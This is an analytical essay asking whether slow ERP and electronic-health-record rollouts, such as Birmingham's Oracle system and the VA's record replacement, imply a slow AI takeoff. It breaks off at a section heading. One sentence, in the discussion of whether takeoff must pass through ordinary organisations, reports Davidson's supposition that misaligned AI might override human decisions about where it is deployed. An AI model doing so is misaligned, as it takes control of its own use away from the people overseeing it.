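# Slow Enterprise IT Integration as Evidence about the Speed of AI Takeoff

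## What takeoff speed means and how slow IT integration bears on it

Large organisations usually need years to bring a new computer system into use, and many of these projects overrun or fail. Most of the examples involve enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs an organisation's finance, purchasing, stock and payroll on one shared set of data, or electronic health records (EHRs), which hospitals and clinics use to keep patient data and order drugs and tests. Some writers treat these difficulties as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) will also transform the world slowly, which would leave society time to adapt. Others think the comparison fails, either because capable AI will not need such laborious installation or because the progress that matters will happen inside AI laboratories.

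Wyndham, a fast-growing Australian municipality of more than 325,000 people, finished a typical ERP project in July 2026. *Atturra completes Wyndham council's three-year overhaul* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the council took three years to move its finance, procurement, assets, human resources, documents and property rates onto a single system, replacing an older Oracle ERP system and a mix of other programs. These functions depend on each other's data. One purchase can change the budget, the asset register and the supplier's account, so departments have to agree on how to record it before the new software can take over. Birmingham City Council in England has fared worse. It switched on its Oracle system in April 2022, as Computer Weekly reported, and was still redoing the work in March 2026, when *Councillor slams 'lack of respect' over delay* (Brock, 2026) described another postponement.

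Integration friction means the time, cost and risk of failure involved in making a new system work inside an existing organisation. How much it could slow AI down depends first on what "slow" means.

### Two measures of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that assists people to AI that far exceeds them and transforms the world. People who argue about its speed often mean different things. Some mean capability takeoff, which is how fast the best AI systems gain abilities, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses them. Others mean economic takeoff, which is how fast AI changes output, work and institutions.

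Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can be years apart. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures capability takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could readily automate all of them, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Davidson puts the chance that this takes less than three years at about 50%. Impact takeoff runs from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95%, which Davidson guesses would take something like ten years, provided that the AI does what its developers intend. The reasons are the usual lags in deploying technology, resistance from workers and organisations that stand to lose, and caution about handing decisions to machines. Davidson holds this view weakly. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide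 deck on the same framework, also distinguishes how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level from how quickly its impact on the world increases over that period.

One common economic definition of a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected this outcome and argued for it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, the definition would be trivial to meet, because a year in which output doubles normally falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

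Output that doubles in *T* years grows at a steady annual rate of 2^(1/*T*) − 1. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano added a parallel condition, that an eight-year doubling come before a two-year one, which means growth of 9% a year before growth of 41%. World output now grows by around 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in about 23 years.

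So a "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be an upheaval. Christiano reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already change the world enormously, so a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner. The economist Tyler Cowen uses similar words for something far milder. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. Added to the roughly 2% he gives as North America's usual rate, that would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28. Integration friction would give society decades to adjust only if takeoff were slow in something close to Cowen's sense. In Christiano's sense, society would have a few years, with the economy already changing faster than any government has had to manage.

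Economic measures can also make steady technical progress look sudden. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. It rises by less than 80% over the four years before that last jump, so it doubles within one year before it has completed a four-year doubling. Christiano's test therefore classes the takeoff as fast, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. If the AI part had tripled each year instead, the takeoff would narrowly have counted as slow.

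Conversely, capabilities may advance quickly while output hardly grows. The deployment gap is the difference in capability between the best existing AI and the AI that organisations use, and integration friction tends to widen it.

### From invention to diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a detailed account of why that gap might persist. It separates four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products and applications that use them. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws.

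The examples, yardsticks and brakes in the table come from Narayanan's slide version of *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents the last two stages as the early and later parts of diffusion.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce more of it | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
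| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps the people using it | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation, such as software fitted to each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

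How fast AI adoption appears can depend on whether it is measured by users or by hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, within two years of its first mass-market product. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Wyndham's three years belong to the last two stages, because the supplier already had a product to sell and the time went into getting a council to run on it. An adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and coming into use, so it can occur even when invention is very rapid.

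The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on the essay, the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop of trying, gathering data and improving, but it took over two decades because each round had to happen on real roads and safety limited how quickly developers could scale it up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to be more like driving than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and firms may be unwilling or legally unable to share their data with AI companies, so an AI system may have to learn sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that their forecast holds however fast methods improve, because they think both risks and benefits come mainly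 from deployment.

### The inference in four premises

ERP and EHR systems do a fixed range of jobs, and specialists have to configure them for each organisation. A general AI agent, by contrast, carries out long, varied tasks with ordinary computer tools, such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a command line, and nobody has to build it for each task. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes an interview in which Karpathy, an AI researcher, suggests thinking of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire".

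Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the most advanced stage of this development, though definitions vary. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, uses a demanding definition, a system that can do on its own what ambitious human adults do, including founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. Byrnes says no such system exists yet. Much of the dispute over integration concerns AI at that level, so evidence about weaker systems settles only part of it.

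The inference from slow software to slow takeoff rests on four premises:

1. Past enterprise systems were slow to integrate, and the projects often failed.
2. The causes lay mostly in organisations, not in weak technology.
3. Those causes will also bind general AI agents.
4. Takeoff has to pass through ordinary organisations.

Better records could overturn premise 1. Birmingham's troubles drew auditors and reporters, but a rollout that finishes in a few months without trouble does not. If most projects went that smoothly, the famous failures would be poor evidence about the typical project. The premise would also be weaker if "failure" usually meant that a project missed an optimistic budget but the system came into use anyway.

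Premise 2 is false only if the software itself is the main cause of delay. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such case, a tool from the EHR company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model was at fault, because its developers had let it base predictions on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only once somebody suspects an infection. Electric motors in early factories, by contrast, worked, but owners gained little from them until they had rearranged their factories around production lines. If delays in enterprise IT come mostly from flaws like the sepsis tool's, better technology should shorten them.

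Premise 3 extends the argument from old software to new AI. It would be false if agents could avoid the delays that held up earlier software. According to the new-hire argument, they could, because a sufficiently capable agent would fit into a firm at least as easily as a new employee does. Second Thoughts raises a related possibility, that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job. However, some causes of delay have little to do with AI's abilities. In Cowen's example, AI multiplies the number of good ideas for drugs by ten, but the US drug regulator keeps approving drugs at its old pace. Premise 3 could therefore be partly true, if agents skip the months of configuration but still have to wait for regulatory approval.

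Whether premise 4 holds depends on the kind of takeoff. A laboratory can use AI to improve AI without waiting for other organisations to adopt it, and Davidson expected fewer deployment lags and lighter regulation in AI research than elsewhere. Capability takeoff can therefore bypass ordinary organisations if such research is enough to reach far superhuman systems, but not if further progress requires experience from real-world use, as it did for self-driving cars. Economic takeoff has fewer ways to bypass them because somebody has to produce the extra output, but a new firm built around AI could do so and take customers from slower rivals. Davidson also considered that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might at some point override human decisions about where to deploy it, and its impact could then grow very suddenly.

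Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect transformative effects to take decades. Cowen says he is optimistic about the technology itself but also expects a slow takeoff, because slow-moving sectors and human bottlenecks make up so much of the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects this conclusion. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls diffusion lag an excuse for what current models cannot do, and expects real AGI, perhaps a decade or two away, to enter firms far more easily than a human recruit does. Steven Byrnes, in a passage Patel quotes, also rejects it, arguing that skilled and enterprising immigrants integrate into an economy immediately and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do.

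## How long ERP rollouts take and how often they fail

An ERP rollout replaces programs that an organisation uses every day, so payroll, accounting and supplier payments have to keep running during the work. Most of the effort goes into adapting the new software and the organisation to each other.

### The stages of a rollout

A rollout usually has seven stages, although they overlap and teams often have to go back a step.

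1. Selection: the organisation works out what it needs, compares suppliers and writes a business case. The budget in that business case is the one that people later use to judge the project.
2. Process mapping: staff write down how they actually handle an invoice, a new recruit or a repair, and decide whether to keep doing it that way.
3. Configuration: specialists set up the accounts, approval limits and pay rules, and connect the package to the other programs that will stay. Where it cannot do what the organisation wants, they may write custom code.
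4. Data migration: the team extracts records from the old systems, corrects them and converts them to the new format.
5. Testing: staff check each function separately, then check whether whole tasks work from start to finish.
6. Training: everybody who orders, approves, pays or reports has to learn the new system.
7. Switch-over, or going live: the organisation stops using the old system, all at once or in phases. Wyndham took the phased route, and Tarre describes a final release that completed the move.

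Reliable timings for the separate stages are hard to find, but whole projects are easier to date. Wyndham's took three years. *Subiaco completes major digital overhaul with TechnologyOne* (Tarre, 2026) describes another three-year project, which put a Western Australian council's services, from property rates to building permits, on one platform. Both timings come from trade-press reports of completed projects, so they indicate how long a successful rollout takes. Birmingham planned to take about 19 months from choosing its software to switching it on, but it took 33 months and the launch failed.

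### What thousands of projects cost

The best evidence on typical outcomes concerns cost. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with a total cost of $56.5 billion in 2015 prices. For 4,677 of them, the records included both the actual cost and the estimate in the final business case. The paper divides actual cost by estimated cost, so a ratio of 1 means that a project cost as much as estimated.

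| Type of project | Number | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,677 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 280.4 |
| ERP | 1,612 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 79.8 |
| Human resources | 459 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| Management information | 216 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 80.0 |
| Supply chain | 684 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 280.4 |
| Other | 1,706 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 239.8 |

Half of the ERP projects cost about 90% of their estimate or less. Across all project types, overruns and underruns were about equally common, whereas most earlier studies had found more overruns. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of projects had far larger overruns than the rest. The worst was a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

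Above a ratio of 2, the overruns follow a power law, which means very large overruns are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The probability density of a ratio *x* is proportional to *x*^−2.3, so among projects that at least double in cost, a share of (*x*/2)^−1.3 reach *x* times their estimate or more. About 41% of them reach four times the estimate, and about 12% reach ten times. If anything, 12% is too low, because the real projects beyond a ratio of 10 lie above the fitted curve.

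Flyvbjerg and colleagues count 495 projects in this tail, about 11% of the 4,677. (They give the share as 26.5%, which does not fit the full sample and may refer only to projects that went over budget.) On the fitted curve, projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. They contribute about 0.9 of the overall mean of 1.8 times the estimate, so the other 89% average almost exactly their budgets. An organisation that plans for an 80% overrun is therefore preparing for something that seldom happens. It will probably finish near its budget, but it has roughly a one in nine chance of spending at least double.

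When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the fitted exponent stayed fairly steady, at 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, but the point where the tail begins varied widely, averaging 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22. An exponent between 2 and 3 means the theoretical variance is infinite, so a few new disasters could shift any average.

Delays matter more than costs for the speed of AI diffusion, but the evidence on them is thinner because only 962 projects had usable schedule data. Their schedule overruns also follow a power law, with an exponent of 3.3 for projects that ran more than about 8% late. By the same calculation as for costs, roughly a quarter of those late projects took at least twice as long as planned, but fewer than 1% took ten times as long, so extreme delays are rarer than extreme overspends.

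The size of cost overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years, even though software and computers improved greatly. This suggests that better technology alone does not make projects more predictable. Projects may still have become cheaper or quicker, because if a project's estimated and actual cost or duration both halve, the ratio between them stays the same. The data end in 2014, before many organisations had moved their ERP systems to the cloud.

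### How one fault can spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. A team that changes how the purchasing module records a supplier may also have to change payments, tax reports and the link to the bank. The researchers compare this to a forest fire, in which the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand next to each other.

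They tested the idea by simulating a system with 300 components. About half had no dependencies, 150 had links to between one and five others, one had links to 25 and one to 75. Each run picked one component at random, gave it a cost overrun of random size and passed the same overrun to every component connected to it, directly or indirectly. After 5,000 runs, the total costs followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data.

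The simulation shows that interdependence can produce such a tail, but it is only weak evidence that it does so in real projects. The simulated tail starts at 28.7 times the budget, whereas the real one starts at 2 times. The researchers also let a single component overrun by as much as 280 units, a limit they took from the worst real project, so very large values were built in. They acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on actual projects. The mechanism is still plausible for ERP, whose purpose is to put many functions on shared data.

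### What the sample leaves out

The researchers asked 367 firms for data, and 29 agreed. Some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients, so together they supplied records from 872 firms. The other half of the sample came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. Organisations that keep good records and are willing to share them probably also manage projects better than most. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, many of which would have been among the worst. Both biases make projects look more successful than they are.

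The ERP projects were also mostly small, with a median budget of about $0.5 million, so the median ratio of 0.9 is little direct evidence about a large council or a multinational company. But project size may matter less than one would expect. When the researchers divided all the projects into three groups by budget, they found no significant difference between the three groups' tails.

A more basic limit is that a cost ratio does not show whether the system works. If someone had recorded Birmingham's project on the day it first launched, the data would have shown a project completed at about twice its original budget, without the four years of repairs and rebuilding that followed.

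### Where the claim that most ERP projects fail comes from

Consultants and journalists often say that most ERP projects fail, citing figures between 50% and 75%. The broader belief that most software projects fail comes in large part from the CHAOS report, a 1994 survey of software projects in general by the Standish Group, a US research firm. The report classed only 16% of projects as successes. Organisations had cancelled another 31%, and the remaining 53% were in use but had come in late, over budget or with fewer features than planned. Adding the last two groups together gives a failure rate of 84%, but most of the projects counted as failures had produced systems that people were using.

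Strict definitions have the same effect elsewhere. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the US Department of Defense, which reported that 35% of its IT projects were within budget in the 2020 fiscal year, so almost two thirds failed by that test. They also cite a study by the consultancy McKinsey and the University of Oxford, which found that large IT projects ran 45% over budget on average. A typical project can do much better than the average. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' own data, the mean ERP project cost 30% more than its estimate, while the median one cost 10% less.

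Requiring a project to pass several tests raises the failure rate further. If a project had an even chance of meeting each of three targets (its budget, its deadline and the savings in its business case), and the results were independent, only one project in eight would meet all three, a failure rate of about 88%. Real results are not independent, since late projects also tend to cost more, but the example shows how "most projects fail" and "the typical project lands near its budget" can both be true. The failures most relevant to the spread of technology are cancelled projects and systems that do not work, which are also the outcomes that a cost ratio measures worst.

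### Birmingham's Oracle system

Birmingham City Council had run its finances, purchasing and payroll on SAP software since 1999, customising it over the years to suit its procedures. It announced in 2018 that it would replace the system, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. In July 2019 it chose Oracle Fusion, a cloud package. The council planned to go live in February 2021 at a cost of £19 million, including only £1 million for contingencies.

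Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reported that the council expected the new system to save £10.9 million over nine years. In August 2019 the council ended its contract with Capita, the outsourcing company that ran the SAP system, and brought in-house more than 300 of Capita's staff, most of whom were not Oracle specialists.

Birmingham City Council had planned to use Oracle's software unmodified and change its own procedures to match, but it customised the software to fit its existing procedures instead. The launch slipped, and by 2021 the budget had doubled to about £40 million. Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* describes multiple warning signs before the launch. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026) reports that the council froze the design only two weeks beforehand and that nobody had tested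 four core parts of the system: the general ledger, accounts payable, accounts receivable and bank reconciliation.

Oracle Fusion went live in April 2022 anyway. Grant Thornton auditor Mark Stocks later told councillors that "there was an optimism bias," Computer Weekly reported.

Birmingham City Council's custom tool for matching accounts to bank statements did not work, and researchers later counted more than 70,000 transaction errors. The council budgeted £5.3 million for support and staff to make corrections by hand. Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system* reports that head teachers waited months to learn their budgets and that some received threats of bailiffs over unpaid bills.

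Birmingham City Council's leaders were slow to learn how serious the problems with its ERP system were. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* summarises Grant Thornton's finding that officers knew of the problems throughout 2022 and up to March 2023. The auditors could not find a report from that period that clearly explained the problems to the cabinet or another committee. In June 2023 the cabinet still believed that another £46 million would fix the urgent faults, according to *Birmingham City Council's IT chaos as costs soar to £109m*.

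In September 2023 the council issued a section 114 notice, which is the nearest thing to bankruptcy in English local government. Grant Thornton, the council's auditor, called the Oracle failure a contributory factor in the council's finances, not a fundamental one. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024), a report commissioned by three trade unions, gives Oracle more weight. It argues that the deficit came from Oracle, rising demand for services and inflation, and that the council had blamed an unaudited £760 million estimate of future equal pay claims. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that the report was significantly inaccurate and misleading about the firm's role as auditor.

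Birmingham City Council decided to install the system again, and the planned date slipped. Minutes from Birmingham City Council (2024) record that a "gold build" was due to go live in June 2025 and that about 3,500 staff were not digitally connected. The government's Birmingham City Council Commissioners, who oversee the council's recovery, later gave April 2026 as the planned date for the new system.

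By January 2026 the target date was July, with a possible delay to September. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project* reports that more than 100 people were working on the project full time, and that the auditor still found no well-established process for ensuring the finance data was ready to move. The auditor also considered 5% a low estimate of the chance that the council would abandon the project.

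The rebuilt system went live in August 2026 without any "showstopper" faults, as Novaknown reported from papers that the programme director gave to the council's audit committee. The council left schools out of it. The project took about seven years from the choice of Oracle in July 2019, or 4.5 times the planned 19 months. On the schedule curve above, about 4% of late projects overrun by that much.

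Apart from the budgets for the first attempt, published cost figures range from £86 million to £216.5 million, mainly because they cover different periods and some include lost income and savings.

| Amount | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £19m–£20m | The 2019 budget for the first attempt, including schools | The Stack, Novaknown |
| £39m–£40m | The revised budget for the first attempt | Brackley and Leaver, Novaknown |
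| £86m | Direct costs up to February 2024 | Brackley and Leaver |
| £108m | Direct costs to 2025/26, as forecast in September 2024 | Birmingham City Council |
| £109m | The original budget plus the overspend of at least £90m that the auditor reported in 2025 | Computer Weekly |
| £128.1m | Spending on both attempts, as reported in November 2026 | Novaknown |
| £131m | The £86m above plus a £45m budget to April 2026 | Brackley and Leaver |
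| £144m | Total cost to 2027/28, as forecast in January 2026 | Computer Weekly |
| £171.5m | The £86m above plus £85.5m of indirect costs | Brackley and Leaver |
| £216.5m | The £131m above plus the same indirect costs | Brackley and Leaver |

The £85.5 million of indirect costs consists of £69 million in planned savings that the council wrote off, £12.5 million for worsening bad debts on business rates and a £4 million shortfall in council tax. Computing wrote in 2025 that the system had "already cost £171 million", which appears to be the same total as Brackley and Leaver's £171.5 million. Comparing it with the £128.1 million figure from late 2026 gives the false impression that the cost fell. The council was under several financial pressures, so how much of the lost savings and taxes to blame on the software is a matter of judgement.

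The direct cost of £128.1 million is the fairest figure to compare with other projects. It is 6.4 times the original budget, for a system that no longer serves schools. On the fitted curve, about 22% of projects that at least double in cost do as badly or worse, which is about 2% of all projects. Birmingham is therefore a poor guide to the typical rollout, but councils and companies still have to allow for an overrun this large.

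### Replacing a whole generation of software

Birmingham also had to respond to its supplier's timetable. SAP released a new ERP product, S/4HANA, in 2015 and announced that it would stop supporting the old one by 2025. It later extended the deadline to 2027, as Computer Weekly reported. Customers could move to S/4HANA, change supplier as Birmingham did, or keep running their finances on the old software without standard support. SAP sells extended support for it until the end of 2030.

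Customers had ten years under the first deadline and have twelve under the present one. If every customer had started a three-year project in 2015, they would all have finished by 2018. Much of the adoption lag across a customer base can therefore come before any project begins. The old system still runs payroll, replacing it is expensive and disruptive, and waiting does little harm while support continues. Faster migration tools could shorten the three-year projects, but they would shorten the wait beforehand only if they made customers willing to start sooner.

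Birmingham used SAP for 23 years before it first tried to switch. If every organisation kept its ERP system that long, only about 4% would replace one each year, and a better product would take more than two decades to reach them all, even if no project failed.

The ERP evidence strongly supports the first half of premise 1, that integration was slow. A successful rollout can take three years, and replacement across all customers takes decades. The second half, that projects often failed, needs qualifying. The typical project finishes near its budget, but roughly one in nine costs at least twice its budget, and the true record is worse by an unknown amount because the data omit cancelled projects. Spectacular failures such as Birmingham's are also the weaker argument for slow diffusion, because far more of the delay comes from organisations that could have replaced a working system years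 earlier but saw no reason to hurry.

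## How hospitals adopted electronic health records and what they gained

A hospital can own an EHR for years before its doctors and nurses do most of their work in it, and more years can pass before patients or budgets benefit. In the United States, public money got the software into hospitals much sooner but did much less to speed up the benefits.

### How quickly hospitals got the software

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, tracks the adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) in non-federal acute care hospitals. It counts a hospital as having a basic EHR if the main site has ten core functions, including doctors' notes, nursing assessments, drug orders and laboratory results. A certified EHR meets federal technical standards.

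| Year | Basic EHR | Certified EHR |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | not yet measured |
| 2010 | 16% | not yet measured |
| 2012 | 44% | 91% |
| 2014 | 76% | 99% |
| 2016 | 88% | 99% |
| 2018 | 98% | 99% |

In 2012, nine in ten hospitals had certified software, but fewer than half had all ten functions of a basic EHR, and 42% still kept some patient charts on paper. The share with a basic EHR did not approach 90% until 2016. This suggests that hospitals took about four years to go from getting certified software to being able to run on it. That estimate is only a rough guide to daily use, because staff may avoid functions that their hospital has.

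### What the HITECH Act paid for

Adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) rose after Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009. From 2011 the government paid hospitals and doctors for "meaningful use" of a certified EHR, which required them to show that they used it for specified tasks.

Most of the hospitals' money came through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013), a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the formula for a year's payment:

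payment = initial amount × Medicare share × transition factor

The initial amount was $2 million, plus $200 for each discharge that year from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. The Medicare share was roughly the proportion of patient-days that Medicare covered, adjusted upward for charity care. The transition factor reduced the payments each year. A hospital that qualified by 2013 received the full amount in its first year, then 75%, 50% and 25%. One that first qualified in 2014 received 75%, 50% and 25%, and one that first qualified in 2015 received 50% and 25%.

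For a hospital with 12,000 discharges a year and a Medicare share of one half, the initial amount comes to about $4.2 million. The hospital would have collected a total of $5.2 million if it started by 2013, $3.1 million if it started in 2014, and $1.6 million if it started in 2015, 70% less than if it had started by 2013.

Penalties began in October 2014. Hospitals that were not meaningful users lost a quarter of the yearly increase in their Medicare rates, then half, then three quarters, according to CMS's *2019 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2018). If rates rose by 2%, a hospital facing the largest penalty got 0.5%. By 2018, more than 96% of eligible hospitals were meaningful users. The programme had paid out $37.9 billion by the end of 2017, including $21.7 billion to hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *EHR Incentive Program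 Status Report December 2017*.

### How much of the rise the Act caused

Some hospitals would have bought EHRs without the payments. To estimate how many, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with kinds that could not claim the payments, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The University of Michigan's summary of their results, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), reports that the share of eligible hospitals with an EHR grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 points to 3.3.

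If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up as much as ineligible ones did, the Act accounts for 7.8 of the 14.2 points a year. At the remaining 6.4 points a year, basic EHRs would have taken over ten years, instead of five, to spread from 16% of hospitals to the 84% that MeriTalk's *Nearly All Hospitals Have Electronic Health Records, Study Finds* gives for 2015. The comparison is imperfect because psychiatric hospitals have different needs from general ones and had hardly begun to adopt EHRs before the Act.

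David Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect in a 2015 paper on independent hospitals. Under their looser definition of an EHR, adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the Act it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013. Most of the money therefore went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway, and each additional adoption cost about $48 million. Their data end in the year the payments began, so they probably miss much of the later effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the Act brought adoption forward by somewhere between two and five or six years, a large change for a technology that took about a decade to spread.

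### The wait for benefits

In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, forecast that EHRs could eventually save American health care more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety. They assumed that about 90% of hospitals and doctors would adopt EHRs, connect them and use them effectively. They also warned that the savings were unlikely without related changes to the health system.

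Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, also of RAND, revisited the forecast in 2013 and found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety. Yearly health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. They blamed the shortfall on slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals that had not redesigned care around the software. The spending figure is weak evidence by itself, since prices and an ageing population also push costs up. The reassessment also came early, when fewer than half of hospitals had a basic EHR. Adler-Milstein said in Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) that the HITECH money might not feel well spent yet, but that it would "a decade from now".

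Nearly all hospitals have since adopted EHRs, but the benefits remain uneven. The clearest disappointment is how much time clinicians spend on them. In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 US doctors and found that they spent almost two hours on EHRs and desk work for every hour with patients. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that primary care doctors at one large system spent about 36 minutes in the EHR per visit, although most visits were scheduled for 30 minutes or less.

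Safety has improved slowly. David Classen and colleagues entered simulated drug orders that would have injured or killed a patient into the EHRs of more than 2,000 hospitals. The systems caught 54% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein compared death rates across hospitals between 2008 and 2013. Each EHR function that a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, but the rate then fell by 0.09 points per function per year as the systems matured. Hospitals with more functions may have differed in other ways, so the functions may not have caused these changes. Still, the pattern fits what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which results get worse before they get better.

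Exchanging records between hospitals has taken longest. ONC's surveys for 2023 found that 70% of hospitals could at least sometimes send, receive, find and integrate records electronically, but only 43% did all four routinely. In 71% of hospitals, clinicians routinely had outside records available when treating a patient, yet only 42% of hospitals said their clinicians often used them. Congress could pay hospitals to install systems, but it was harder to get busy doctors to open another hospital's notes.

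### The Veterans Affairs replacement

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has been trying to replace its record system since 2001. The old system, VistA, has run for more than 30 years and serves a health system for over 9 million veterans. Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told legislators in September that VA had abandoned three attempts because of concerns about planning, high costs and missing capabilities (Harris 2026, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*). VA began a fourth attempt in 2017 and signed a contract with the supplier Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

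The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched over in October 2020. VA's inspector general later found that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that clinicians did not know existed, and linked the fault to harm in 149 patients. VA paused the rollout in 2021 and added four sites in 2022. It stopped again in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. Only one more site, in North Chicago, went live before 2026.

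VA then sped up, bringing 13 sites live in six months of 2026 after needing 41 months for the first six, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. That is roughly fifteen times as many sites per month, although the earlier period includes the pauses. GAO connects the faster pace with standardised processes and workflows. Will (2026), in *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel*, reports that Oracle blames the early delays on past VA leaders who approved "highly localized designs". Oracle has reasons to blame its customer, but Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, reports that VA's own contracting documents also mention "extensive site-specific customizations". Birmingham made a similar choice when it customised its Oracle software to fit existing procedures.

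The US Department of Defense installed the same Oracle product as VA, but configured it differently. It started at four sites in 2017 and finished in March 2024, when VA had six sites live. The product alone cannot explain VA's delay, which supports the premise that the main causes are organisational. VA's acceleration also shows that an organisation can remove much of the delay once it stops redesigning the system at every site.

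Even so, VA had only 19 of about 170 planned sites live by late 2026, nine years after the programme began. It plans 26 more in 2027 and would then need to average about 31 a year to finish by the end of 2031. It is still unclear whether the sites gain anything. VA officials told GAO that the first four hospitals of 2026, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their targets. The officials took this to mean that the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before the switch. A user survey was not complete, and VA had not fully implemented 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations, including one for a full schedule.

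The program's cost has been as hard to estimate as its timetable. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question VA’s EHRM Program Cost Estimate as April Restart Nears* reports estimates of $16.1 billion in 2019, $49.8 billion in 2022 from an independent review, and $37.2 billion in 2025 from VA. The 2025 figure was probably lower because it left out running costs, since Will reported in September 2026 that VA expected to spend about $37 billion on deployment plus $11 billion on keeping the system running. By November, VA's estimate was $56.5 billion and auditors were still waiting for the records behind it, according to *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026). VA had raised the limit on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion in August.

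### England's National Programme for IT

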